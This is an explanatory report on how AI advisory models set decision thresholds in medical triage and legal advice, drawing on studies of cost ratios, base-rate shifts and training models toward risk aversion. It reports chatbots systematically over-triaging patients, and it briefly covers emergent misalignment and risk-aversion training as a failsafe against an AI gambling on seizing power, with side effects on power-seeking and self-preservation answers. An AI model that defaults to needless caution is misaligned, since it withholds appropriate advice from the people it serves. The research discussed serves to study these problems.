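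Higher estimates after training can be an improvement. If the original model gave patients like the man 8% and the town copy gives them 15%, the labels may have corrected an error, but the developer needs outcomes to know. Outcomes are harder to get in law because disputes that settle never produce a verdict. Those that reach trial are not a typical sample, so the share of trials won is a poor guide to the chance of winning the rest. A developer can still give the legal model the same disputes before and after fine-tuning to see whether its estimates moved, even without verdicts to show which estimates were more accurate.

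## The cost of one threshold where stakes differ

A model can estimate every patient's risk correctly and still give bad advice, because its threshold may suit somebody else. The argument against a fixed posture on these grounds has four steps:

1. The right threshold for acting depends on how bad each possible error would be.
2. How bad the errors are differs between users and between settings.
3. A model with a fixed posture applies the same threshold to everyone.
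4. It therefore gives some people worse advice than its own knowledge would allow.

The first step follows from the formula for the decision threshold. For the second, Yamin and colleagues argue that there is "no universally correct utility function" for triage. They note that a busy city hospital may reasonably weigh the two errors differently from an isolated clinic, a parent worried late at night or an organisation that pays for public healthcare. The third step is the weakest, because some models may adjust to each case.

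### The size of the loss

Suppose the island clinic installs a model trained to the town clinic's 10:1 ratio. The model correctly estimates the risk for the man with the tight chest at 15% and recommends sending him to hospital. Measured in unnecessary transfers, the average harm from sending him is 0.85, compared with 0.45 from keeping him. Over 1,000 such patients, the extra harm equals that of 400 unnecessary transfers.

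The opposite mismatch can do more harm. Training on hindsight labels can produce a model with a 1:1 posture, which advises the man to stay home. In the town, the average harm from that advice is equivalent to 1.5 unnecessary trips, compared with 0.85 for advising him to go. The difference is equivalent to 650 unnecessary trips per 1,000 patients.

For any patient who gets the wrong advice, the loss in units of one unnecessary referral is

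$$(1+r) \times |p - t|$$

where $r$:1 is the right cost ratio, $t$ is the threshold that goes with it and $p$ is the patient's risk. For the man on the island, this is 4 × (0.25 − 0.15), or 0.4. Patients whose risk is below 9% or above 25% lose nothing, so the total for a real clinic would be much smaller than 400. If 100 of its 1,000 patients had risks spread evenly between 9% and 25%, and the rest were outside that range, the island would lose about 32 units.

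No single threshold gives both clinics the right advice about the man, because he should be referred in the town and stay at home on the island. Suppose a developer sets a compromise threshold, assuming that the clinics see equal numbers of similar patients and that a missed emergency is equally bad in both places. If a missed emergency is as bad as ten unnecessary town trips or three unnecessary island transfers, one transfer counts as 3.3 trips. An unnecessary referral then counts as 2.2 trips on average across the two clinics, which gives a ratio of 4.6:1 and a threshold of 18%. At that threshold the man stays at home in both places, which is the wrong advice in the town.

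The choice between models can also depend on how heavily each type of error is penalised. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three general-purpose models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on statistics from Nigerian primary health centres. The models could treat each patient at the centre, refer them that day or refer them immediately. The winner was different under each of three sets of penalties. When missed emergencies carried by far the largest penalty, referring everyone immediately beat all the models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest. With balanced penalties, Llama 3.3 70B was slightly ahead.

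Llama 3.1 8B ranked first when unnecessary referrals were heavily penalized, although it referred only 23 of 100 emergencies immediately and the other 77 later that day. Gabriel and Olawuyi chose the penalties themselves, half of their cases were emergencies, and they work for a company that runs a triage tool in Nigerian clinics. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which model to buy, but a clinic that read only one of them could easily pick a model with the wrong risk posture for its patients.

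### Unneeded referrals in tests

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten ChatGPT models 45 real requests for advice from an "ask the doctor" website. Two physicians had agreed that two of the patients needed emergency care, 30 needed a doctor's appointment and 13 could look after themselves. With a default prompt that only defined these three levels of care, the models recognised 13.4% of the self-care cases. Across all three prompts, 88% of the models' errors were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed.

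The 88% depends on the mix of cases, since a set with more emergencies would have given the models more chances to under-triage. The 13.4% doesn't depend on the mix, but it isn't a threshold, because Kopka and Feufel did not ask for probabilities. The models may have overestimated the danger of harmless symptoms, or they may have given almost no weight to the burden of an unneeded appointment.

Some models recognised more self-care cases with better prompts. A prompt that told them to compare the case with typical ones and to imagine carrying out the advice raised the share recognised to 29.8%, and GPT-4.1's share rose from 0% to 43.8%. Another prompt, which told the models to question their first interpretation, raised GPT-4.1's share to 39.2%, but the model then failed to recommend emergency care in 4 of its 20 answers about the two emergencies. With every prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised at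 most about 3% of self-care cases. None of the prompts mentioned how bad an unneeded appointment was, so GPT-5.2 might still have responded to one that said how bad it was relative to missing a case that needed care.

Over-caution has not faded steadily as models improved. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT versions on the same 45 cases. Over-triage accounted for all of the errors by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69% of those by o4-mini-high and 99% of those by GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

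A model can also lean toward caution on one decision and away from it on another. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from an emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had. But Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 chose hospital admission too often, while the two GPT-5 models tended to miss patients whom the physicians had admitted.

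Harada found too little urgency in emergencies, as did Ramaswamy and colleagues, so over-caution isn't universal. All these results come from general-purpose models and consumer products. They show how far a default posture can be from the one doctors would choose, but none measures the effect of fine-tuning for a profession.

### What an unnecessary referral costs

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the two errors asymmetric because under-triage can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly increases healthcare use. But one patient's unnecessary visit can also delay another patient's treatment, and the length of that delay depends on how crowded the hospital is.

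Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have*, simulated the emergency department of a large British teaching hospital, using records from 2015 and 2016. About 20% of its patients had low-acuity problems, meaning they needed at most advice, a prescription or a urine test, and no hospital follow-up. The simulation removed these patients and recorded how long the others stayed. The last column of the table is calculated from the average stays.

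| Low-acuity patients removed | Average stay of the other patients | Total time saved for others, per visit avoided in this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 minutes | – |
| One third | 210 minutes | about 350 minutes |
| Two thirds | 194 minutes | about 190 minutes |
| All | 185 minutes | about 110 minutes |

An unnecessary visit therefore took about three times as much time from other patients when the department was most crowded as when it was least crowded. If the harm of an unnecessary trip varied that much over a day and the harm of a missed emergency stayed the same, the ratio of the second harm to the first would fall from 10:1 at quiet times to about 3:1 at busy ones. The same clinic would then need to give the man with the tight chest different advice at different hours.

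Squires and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cost of sending low-acuity patients to a family doctor on the same site. Opening that service from nine to five cost 23 pence for each minute it saved a sicker patient. Keeping it open all night instead of closing at nine in the evening cost 78 pence per minute, because diverting patients helps less when the department is quieter. These amounts are approximate because the simulation relied on four clinicians' estimates of how long most tasks take.

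Low-acuity visits are only part of the crowding problem. Removing all of them in the simulation raised the share of sicker patients who left within four hours from 61% to 73%, still below the national target of 95%. Ahmed, Aqeel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 observational studies in *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* and identified "boarding", in which admitted patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed, as a major cause. A man with indigestion who goes home doesn't add to that queue. In those studies, crowding consistently delayed pain relief, antibiotics and stroke assessment, but the evidence on deaths was mixed.

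Transfers between hospitals also cost money. *Costs of Transfer From Nontrauma to Trauma Centers* compared patients with minor injuries who moved to a trauma centre with similar patients admitted to a local hospital. Care over 30 days cost 6.5% more for the transferred patients, which added about 1.09 million Canadian dollars a year. The study assumed the transferred patients would otherwise have stayed in a local hospital, so the extra cost was higher if some could have gone home. An average in dollars is also a poor measure of a local shortage such as the island's, where one transfer uses the only helicopter.

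When ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, it advised a doctor's appointment rather than a trip to hospital. An unneeded appointment next week does less harm than an unneeded trip to a crowded hospital, so a model might reasonably have a very low threshold for recommending an appointment and a higher one for sending someone to hospital.

### Excess caution in legal advice

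In contract review, excess caution mostly wastes lawyers' time. Suppose a firm trains a model on large contracts, where missing a serious problem is twenty times as bad as wasting half an hour, then uses it for a bulk review of small supplier contracts, where it is only five times as bad. The model flags every clause with more than about a 5% chance of a serious problem, although the threshold should now be about 17%. If 1,000 clauses each have an 8% chance, the model flags them all and wastes 920 half-hours. Flagging none would have missed 80 problems, which is as bad as wasting 400 half-hours. The lower threshold therefore leaves the firm worse off by the equivalent of 520 half-hours, or 260 hours of work.

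This calculation assumes that somebody reads every flag. Suppose the review also includes 20 clauses with a 40% chance of a serious problem. A model with a 17% threshold flags only those 20, of which 8 have serious problems. The more cautious model flags 1,020 clauses, of which 88 have serious problems. A lawyer who checks 100 of these flags at random will find about nine problems, compared with the eight she would find by checking the first model's 20 flags. On average, she will find fewer than one of the eight problems in the riskiest clauses. Sorting the flags by probability would fix most of this if the model supplies usable probabilities.

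Advice about suing can be too cautious for one client and about right for another. Take a $100,000 claim that costs $20,000 to bring, win or lose, with no settlement offer. A multinational that cares only about the average result should sue if its chance of winning is above 20%. A self-employed builder with $25,000 in savings would have $105,000 after winning but only $5,000 after losing. If equal percentage changes in her savings matter equally to her (a logarithmic utility function), her break-even probability $p$ satisfies

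$$p \times \ln\frac{105}{25} = (1-p) \times \ln\frac{25}{5}$$

which gives 53%. A model that recommends suing only above 50% would suit the builder fairly well. The multinational would lose by following it, because each claim with a 40% chance of winning is worth $20,000 on average after costs, and the model would advise against all of them. Lowering the model's threshold to 20% would fix the advice to the multinational, but the model would then tell the builder to risk most of her savings on claims she would probably lose.

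### When one threshold is good enough

Professional protocols have fixed thresholds too. In its trauma care guidance, the American College of Surgeons accepts an over-triage rate of 25% to 35%, according to a study in *Abstracts of the ICARE 2023 77th SIAARTI National Congress* (2023). *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives the matching limit for under-triage as 5%. In England, the NHS 111 online symptom checker takes users through predetermined questions under a single set of rules.

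*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared NHS 111, which follows fixed rules, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten invented patients. Each got nine right, though ten cases are too few to rank the three. NHS 111 offered a call from a nurse to a patient with acute glaucoma who needed the emergency department. Both chatbots sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a family doctor could have treated it.

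The comparison with protocols is a good defence of a trained-in posture only if the posture has the same safeguards. A protocol covers one kind of decision, anyone can read it, and its authors can revise it openly. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* examined one such revision. Once the updated rules were fully in place, the risk that a patient with a minor injury would go straight to a trauma centre fell by 14%, although over-triage had risen while the rules were being introduced. A hospital could treat a model's posture like a protocol if the developer published the measured threshold, limited the model to one service and let clinicians overrule it. A consumer chatbot with an unknown threshold has none of these safeguards.

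A fixed threshold also does little harm where the costs are nearly uniform. Suppose a telephone line serves one hospital, and the right ratio for its callers varies between 8:1 and 12:1 while the model uses 10:1. The most that any caller can lose is

$$\frac{|r - r'|}{1 + r'}$$

where $r$:1 is the right ratio and $r'$:1 is the model's. This comes to 0.18 of an unnecessary referral, and only callers with risks between about 8% and 11% can lose anything. On the island, where the right ratio is 3:1, the same model can cost a patient up to 0.64. Uniform costs are a reasonable assumption for a narrow service, unless crowding changes a lot over the day.

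The third step of the argument fails if the model has learned a utility function instead of a threshold, because it could then send the man if he were in the town and keep him if he were on the island. This works only if the case text reveals the stakes. The man probably doesn't know that his transfer would use the only helicopter, so the clinic would have to add that to his message. The model would also have to work out how much worse an unnecessary transfer is when it ties up the only helicopter.

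Yamin and colleagues tested an easier version of this task by stating the cost ratio in the prompt. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios such as 100:1. Yamin and colleagues did not test cases that only implied the stakes, and none of their models had been trained to hold a fixed risk posture. Such training might make a model less responsive to costs stated in the prompt.

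A model that adapts its threshold to the stakes can do better than a fixed threshold even if it sometimes misjudges them. Suppose it serves both clinics and sometimes mistakes one for the other. For a man with a 15% risk, each mistake in the town means a loss equivalent to 0.65 town trips, and each mistake on the island means a loss of 0.4 transfers, or about 1.3 town trips. The best single threshold, 18%, loses 0.65 trips for every such patient in the town and nothing on the island. If the two places have equal numbers of these patients, the adaptive model does better across both clinics only if it confuses them less than about a third of the time.

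## Transfer to other domains, larger stakes and new case mixes

A 10:1 model can fail the island clinic while applying its threshold exactly as trained. A model that moves to new work may also stop applying that threshold, because the posture it learned was tied to the old work. The new work can differ in the share of serious cases, in the stakes or in the subject, and each difference should affect a good adviser in its own way:

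| What changes | Example | The probability estimate should | The threshold should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of serious cases | The town clinic's model takes over a public telephone line | Change | Stay at 9% |
| Stakes | A legal model moves from small claims to large ones | Stay the same | Change if one error becomes worse relative to the other |
| Subject | A triage model starts answering questions about medication | Depend on the new evidence | Depend on how bad the new errors are |

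Moving a model to a new use often changes the domain, the stakes and the case mix at once, so a tester has to vary them one at a time to separate their effects. Researchers have done this for domain and stakes, mostly with models trained on gambles. No published experiment appears to vary the share of serious cases for a model trained to hold a fixed risk posture, but simple arithmetic shows what could go wrong.

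### A different share of serious cases

Suppose that 10% of the town clinic's chest-pain patients have an emergency. The man with the tight chest is at 15% because descriptions like his are somewhat more common among emergencies than among other cases. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

$$\text{odds for this patient} = \text{odds for all patients} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the description is among emergencies than among other cases. The odds of an emergency are 0.11 for all chest-pain patients and 0.18 for the man, so his likelihood ratio is about 1.6.

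Now suppose the clinic uses the same model on a public telephone line, where only 2% of callers with chest pain have an emergency. If the likelihood ratio is still 1.6, a caller with the man's description has a 3% chance of an emergency, so at 10:1 he should stay at home.

A model that learned to link features directly to actions will send him anyway. At the town clinic, the share of emergencies helped to determine which descriptions the doctor labelled "go". The model learned the labels without learning that they depended on that share, so it carries the town's case mix to the telephone line. There it behaves as though it had a different cost ratio:

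$$r_{new} = r_{old} \times \frac{\text{odds of an emergency in the old setting}}{\text{odds of an emergency in the new setting}}$$

| Setting | Chest-pain cases that are emergencies | Chance for the man's description | Cost ratio implied by the old rule | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public telephone line | 2% | 3% | 54:1 | 2% |
| Town clinic | 10% | 15% | 10:1 | 9% |
| Ambulance service | 40% | 51% | 1.7:1 | 38% |

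The model has the same weights in every row, but it is too cautious on the telephone line and reckless in the ambulance service, where it keeps patients with a 35% risk at home. The formula also accounts for including each emergency ten times in the training data, which makes the odds of an emergency ten times higher in training than in the clinic.

In law, the same mechanism can reverse the posture a firm wanted. Suppose a firm trains a model on claims that are worth $100,000 and cost $20,000 to bring. Its lawyers have already screened these claims, so half would win. A claim breaks even at a 20% chance of winning, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 4:1. If the firm then puts the model on a public website where only 10% of claims would win, the old rule implies a cost ratio of 36:1. The model will recommend suing on claims with a 3% chance of winning, which lose the client $17,000 on average.

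A model that compares a probability with a threshold can avoid these errors if its probability is right for the new setting. If it is told that 2 in 100 callers have an emergency, it should keep its threshold at 9%, lower its estimate for the man from 15% to 3%, and advise him to stay at home. If its estimates still reflect the town's patients, it will keep reporting 15% and make the same mistake as the other model. The clinic can then correct the estimate without retraining the model by multiplying the reported odds by 0.18, which is the odds of an emergency among the new callers divided by the odds among the town's patients. The clinic can't make this correction if the model only answers "go" or "stay", because it has no reported probability to adjust.

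This correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both places. Healthy callers might describe indigestion more dramatically than clinic patients do, which would make a worrying description weaker evidence. The clinic would need to follow up some callers to find out.

A tester can check for the problem by adding a sentence about the setting to each case, then asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If the estimate falls to 3% and the model still sends the man, its advice is probably based on his description rather than the estimate.

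### From gambles to other subjects

In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave some of their gamble-trained models a questionnaire on financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risk-taking. Models trained towards different utility functions differed most in their willingness to take financial risks. The researchers suggest that training on money lotteries mainly changed the models' attitude to money.

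If that holds for advisory models, a developer can't assume that a risk posture learned from settlement offers will carry over to questions about medication. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from small models describing themselves instead of making decisions.

A year later, Dhoot and colleagues tested larger models on choices. Some of their test gambles replaced the model's own money with GPU hours (time on the chips that run AI models), lives saved or a user's money. The table shows how often the two Gemma models chose the option that is best under the CARA formula. "Constitution" is the written description that worked best for each model. "Tie training" is SFT on 1,000 worked low-stakes gambles, 300 of which have two or three options tied for best.

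| Model | Own money | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, before training | 10% | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-12B, constitution | 86% | 75% | 32% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-12B, tie training | 59% | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B, before training | 14% | 23% | 15% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-31B, constitution | 91% | 81% | 15% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-31B, tie training | 89% | 54% | 35% | 81% |

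The columns use different mixes of stakes, so each figure is best compared with the same model's figure before training.

The constitution made both models much more careful with GPU hours, but it had a weaker effect on a user's money, and almost none in the larger model. This is probably in part because its wording limits the model's caution to its own resources. The training gambles also concerned the model's own money, but they stated no such limit, and models trained on them became careful with a user's money without being told to. Developers should therefore state any boundary they want a risk posture to have, and check that the text doesn't exclude clients if they want the posture to cover them.

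A low transfer score is a fault only if the posture suits the new subject, and it's less clear that caution suits decisions about lives saved. Applied to lives with $a = 0.01$, the CARA formula ranks saving 70 people for certain above a coin flip between saving 1,000 and saving nobody, although the coin flip saves 500 on average. Someone planning a vaccination campaign might be glad that the larger Gemma model didn't follow the formula here.

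Some models without posture training also take different risks depending on who benefits. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing, played for themselves, for another AI or for a person. Five of the nine were more cautious for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 valued the coin flip at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a person, while the values for Claude Opus 5 were 9.1 and 8.0 respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. The same training data could therefore produce different postures towards clients in different base models.

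The subject of a decision can affect a model's risk posture as much as the beneficiary does. Across 13 realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were usually close to risk-neutral, but both became strongly risk-averse when they managed a pension fund for teachers. Tests about only crops or bus routes would not have predicted this. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the scenarios. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models depart from risk neutrality when a scenario draws attention to knock-on effects or to duties such as a fund manager's, though they base this partly on the models' own explanations, which may not be accurate.

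A posture may also fail to transfer when the subject stays the same but the form of the question changes. Dhoot and colleagues hid gambles inside longer tasks, replaced percentages with words such as "likely", asked for a decision through a software tool, or asked the model to divide a budget. On these tests, the best constitution-trained Qwen models made the recommended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on gambles. On the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as constitution training or better.

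When given no list of options, models trained on gambles often answered in the format of their training examples and put the entire budget into the gamble. A triage model trained on one-line "go" or "stay" labels could have a similar problem in a long conversation with a patient.

The same two Qwen models had made the recommended choice only 54% and 39% of the time on ordinary lists of gambles. Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the training mostly failed. Some of the difference from the other tests may arise because only the lists came with an instruction to think briefly.

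### From small stakes to large ones

The largest decisions a model will face are usually too rare and expensive to train on. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles with prizes far larger than the world economy. The untrained model chose the safe option in 2% of these cases. The rate rose to about 70% after SFT or tie training, 52% after DPO and 39% with activation steering.

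Caution learned on small gambles partly carried over to larger ones, across a range that Zhang and colleagues put at 98 orders of magnitude. They conclude that this caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe against an AI system that might gamble on seizing power. The rise in safe choices from 2% to 52% after DPO could mean that DPO removed the old preference without creating a firm new one, since a model choosing at random between two options would pick the safe one half the time.

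Small differences between the methods may not mean much. The abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* on the conference website reports 65% for SFT, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO. It also reports that activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the three training methods on newer models. These are the rates at which Gemma-4-31B made the recommended choice:

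| Training | Medium stakes | High stakes | Astronomical stakes | Bets that catch excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 14% | 3% | 82% |
| Constitution | 86% | 89% | 97% | 62% |
| SFT on small gambles | 59% | 50% | 34% | 97% |
| Tie training on small gambles | 90% | 89% | 87% | 99% |
| DPO on small gambles | 21% | 15% | 4% | 82% |

After SFT, the model became less cautious as the stakes grew. With the constitution, it became more cautious, but high scores at large stakes are weaker evidence than they seem that the model learned the CARA formula. In one medium-stakes question, the model chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 with a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 with a 22% chance of losing $70,000. Under the formula with $a = 0.01$ per dollar, the loss weighs so heavily that the size of the gain hardly matters. The correct answer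 is therefore the option with the smaller chance of loss, which a model could pick without having learned the formula.

The bets in the last column help detect this shortcut. One offers an 82% chance of $749 and otherwise nothing, while the other has a 14% chance of nothing, a 6% chance of $10.50 and an 80% chance of well over $1,000. The CARA formula ranks the first bet higher because $10.50 is worth little more than nothing under it. A model that avoids the bet with the largest chance of the worst outcome would choose the second. So would a risk-neutral agent, so one wrong answer doesn't prove excess caution. But the constitution-trained model had moved away from risk neutrality, so the shortcut is the likelier explanation, and it would also fit the model's over-caution near the point of indifference. A legal model using this shortcut could seem sensible on a claim that would ruin the client,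 yet give away money on small ones.

Tie training came closer to the intended function on this model. This may be because a tie lies exactly on the boundary between two choices, so it contains the information that a developer loses by removing ambiguous patients from a training set. But at these stakes, the other three models in the experiment made the recommended choice less often after tie training than after ordinary SFT.

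Some released models become more cautious as the stakes rise even though nobody trained them to follow a particular utility function. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a coin flip that paid either half or one and a half times its average value, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. They measured how much of the average each model would give up for certainty:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
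|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million.

This increase is far slower than CARA would produce. A CARA agent that gave up 10% at $10 would, at $10 million, take almost any sum above the guaranteed $5 million. Under constant relative risk aversion, the percentage would not change. The models' default risk aversion lies between the two, so a developer who wants either pattern has to change how the model responds to scale as well as how cautious it is at one scale.

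The cause of the increase is unclear. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people also become more risk-averse as real stakes grow, and that models may have picked this up from human writing. Another possibility is that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and avoid harm, also teaches a caution that grows with the consequences. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng examine how such training shapes models' risk preferences, in a paper first circulated as *How Ethical Should AI Be?*

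A pilot on small cases can mislead a buyer about how a model will handle large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's risk posture hardly changed with rewording, but it did change when the sums grew. A law firm that tried a model on $10,000 disputes would need to measure the model's threshold again before using it on $1 million disputes.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on repeated decisions instead of single gambles by having them play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. Every player started with 1,000 chips, and the researchers raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets how many chips a player needs to enter a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. They recorded how often each model entered a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared.

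Most models played fewer hands as the price rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious, barely changed. GPT-5.4 mainly cut its raises. Rong and colleagues interpret these results as differences in how flexibly the models respond to risk.

Playing more cautiously isn't necessarily the better response. Players take turns paying the forced bets even if they fold, so a higher blind makes both waiting and playing more expensive. With 1,000 chips and a blind of 200, a player who keeps folding soon runs out. The study shows that models respond differently to the same change in stakes, but not which of them responded well.

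Results also depended on the other players. Against copies of itself, each model won about 17% of hands, as symmetry would suggest. At tables with six different models, GPT-5.4 won 31% and Gemini 8%. A cautious posture may be a similar disadvantage in settlement talks, where an opponent who knows that a model always advises its client to settle can offer less. A test in which the model advises on fixed offers would not detect this effect.

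### Side effects of training a posture

Training a model to be cautious can change attitudes unrelated to the intended trade-off. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models became more likely to prefer a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one. This was the largest consistent side effect, and it appeared even in the smaller Qwen model, which had learned little of the intended risk aversion, so a developer could get the side effect without much of the intended risk posture.

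The preference for earlier payment may have come from the constitution, which praises "modest, reliable compensation" and being content with enough, or it could be a form of caution, since later rewards are often less certain. A tester could distinguish these explanations by guaranteeing both payments, for example $35,000 today or $50,000 in two years from a fund that can't fail. A model that has only become averse to risk would have no new reason to take the earlier payment, but one that has become impatient would, and it would give poor advice to an injured client who doesn't need the money right away.

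Other changes were smaller. Power-seeking changed modestly, preference for wealth stayed close to its original level, and answers about self-preservation moved in different directions in different models. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, so good scores on such a test after fine-tuning are not evidence that a model's other attitudes are unchanged. Dhoot and colleagues advise against relying on risk-aversion training as a safety measure until researchers understand these links better.

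A more serious possibility is that narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Later that year, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner and colleagues, described models trained on purpose to show it. Dhoot and colleagues compare the sudden improvement in their Gemma models after about two million tokens with threshold-like effects in Turner's work. If side effects can appear just as suddenly, finding none early in training is weak evidence that the finished model will have none.

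For an advisory model, the danger would be example answers that look reckless without their context. The island doctor has a good reason to keep a man with a 15% risk, but a training set that contains only his symptoms and the word "stay" leaves that reason out. A model trained on such examples could learn the doctor's threshold, or it could learn that patients' safety matters little. The second outcome is only a conjecture, as sound medical labels are very different from deliberately harmful advice. Developers can guard against it by including the reason in the answers, and can check for it by comparing how the model handles questions unrelated to triage before and after training. If broad misbehaviour did appear, further training might remove it, as it did when Vaugrante and colleagues retrained their harmful models, but the developer would have to measure the threshold again.

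## Who sets the trade-off in the training data

A developer who trains a model on a doctor's labels also copies how the doctor weighs one kind of error against another. Part of that weighting may come from a guideline, and the developer can change it by choosing which of the doctor's answers to use. Many people can change the weighting before a patient reads the model's advice, and most of them never see it written as a number.

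### Thresholds in clinical guidelines

In England, family doctors who suspect cancer can consult *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), a guideline for the health service from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It recommends urgent referral for anyone aged 40 or over who has jaundice or who coughs up blood for no known reason. The recommendations list ages and symptoms without probabilities, but NICE explains that the committee generally recommended urgent referral or investigation when at least 3% of people with a symptom turn out to have cancer. At that threshold, 97 people without cancer are referred or investigated for every 3 who have it, which implies that the committee treated missing one cancer as about 32 times as bad as one unnecessary referral or investigation.

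The previous guideline used a range of percentages, few below 5% (19:1). The committee wanted to find more cancers and settled on 3% after considering the expense and clinical downsides of extra referrals. In later replies to comments on the guideline, NICE called the figure a consensus and the approach pragmatic.

The committee made two exceptions to the 3% threshold. It accepted a lower threshold for children, without naming a figure, and it exempted tests that family doctors can easily order themselves, such as chest X-rays. Both fit the formula, because a child usually loses more years of life to a missed cancer than an adult does, and an X-ray is less of a burden than a hospital referral.

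Two countries can also use different thresholds for the same drug. In England, NICE's *Quality statement 3* says doctors should offer cholesterol-lowering medicine, usually a statin, to adults with at least a 10% chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the US guideline, calls a ten-year risk of 3% to 5% "borderline", and US doctors can consider treatment starting at that level.

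| Guideline | Threshold | Implied cost ratio | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cancer, England | 3% | 32:1 | Refer or investigate urgently |
| Statins, England | 10% over ten years | 9:1 | Offer the medicine |
| Statins, US | 3% over ten years | 32:1 | Consider the medicine |

The gap between the two statin thresholds is smaller than it looks. The new US calculator's risk estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old one's, and Guideline Central reports that a 3% threshold on the new calculator covers about as many adults as 5% on the old one. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* specifies a different calculator, QRISK3, for doctors in England. They can also prescribe a statin below 10% risk if the patient wants one, according to the magazine Practice Nurse.

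Statins prevent only some heart attacks, so the statin ratios depend on the drug's effect as well as the patient's risk. Suppose ten years of treatment prevents a quarter of heart attacks. A patient with a 10% risk then takes the pills for a 2.5% chance of avoiding one. That is worthwhile if a heart attack is at least 40 times as bad as ten years of pills. At a 3% risk, a heart attack would have to be about 133 times as bad.

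Suppose a developer trains a model on answers from doctors in both countries. For a patient with a 6% risk, the US answers suggest discussing a statin and the English ones mostly don't. The model's advice will depend on which country supplied more of the examples, and the developer may not have checked how many came from each.

A guideline committee can change the advice given to millions of people at once. Nearly 25 million more US adults qualify for a statin under the 2026 guideline than under the previous one, or about one in nine of the adults covered by the estimate, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised thirty-year risk, so the committee also changed which outcomes count. A model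 that learned the old guideline will keep giving the old advice until somebody retrains it or puts the new rules in its instructions.

### From the guideline to the patient

The table shows how NICE's ratio carries through the development of a hypothetical model, using the example of a woman whose symptoms indicate a 4% chance of cancer.

| Who | What they might do | Cost ratio afterwards | Advice at 4% |
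|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline committee | Sets a threshold of 3% | 32:1 | Refer |
| Doctors who write example answers | Refer only from 5%, because local clinics are full | 19:1 | Wait |
| Annotators who compare answers | Prefer reassuring answers, which moves the threshold to 8% | 11.5:1 | Wait |
| Rubric authors | Deduct 10 points for a missed cancer and 1 for an unneeded referral | 10:1 | Wait |
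| Developer | Counts every missed cancer four times | 40:1 | Refer |
| Regulator | Requires a doctor to review the advice | Unchanged | The doctor can overrule it |
| Hospital | Adds an instruction to refer only from 5% | 19:1 | Wait |
| Patient | Would accept a needless test to be sure | Above 24:1 | Refer |

In the table, each step completely replaces the one before. In practice, training often moves a model only part of the way to the new trade-off. The hospital's instruction might also have very little effect, since some of the models Yamin and colleagues tested barely responded to a stated cost ratio. The patient's wishes count only if the model or a doctor asks about them.

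The doctors and annotators in this example changed the ratio without writing down a number. If the hospital later asked why the model's threshold was 8% after the third step, the developer would find nothing about it in the training records.

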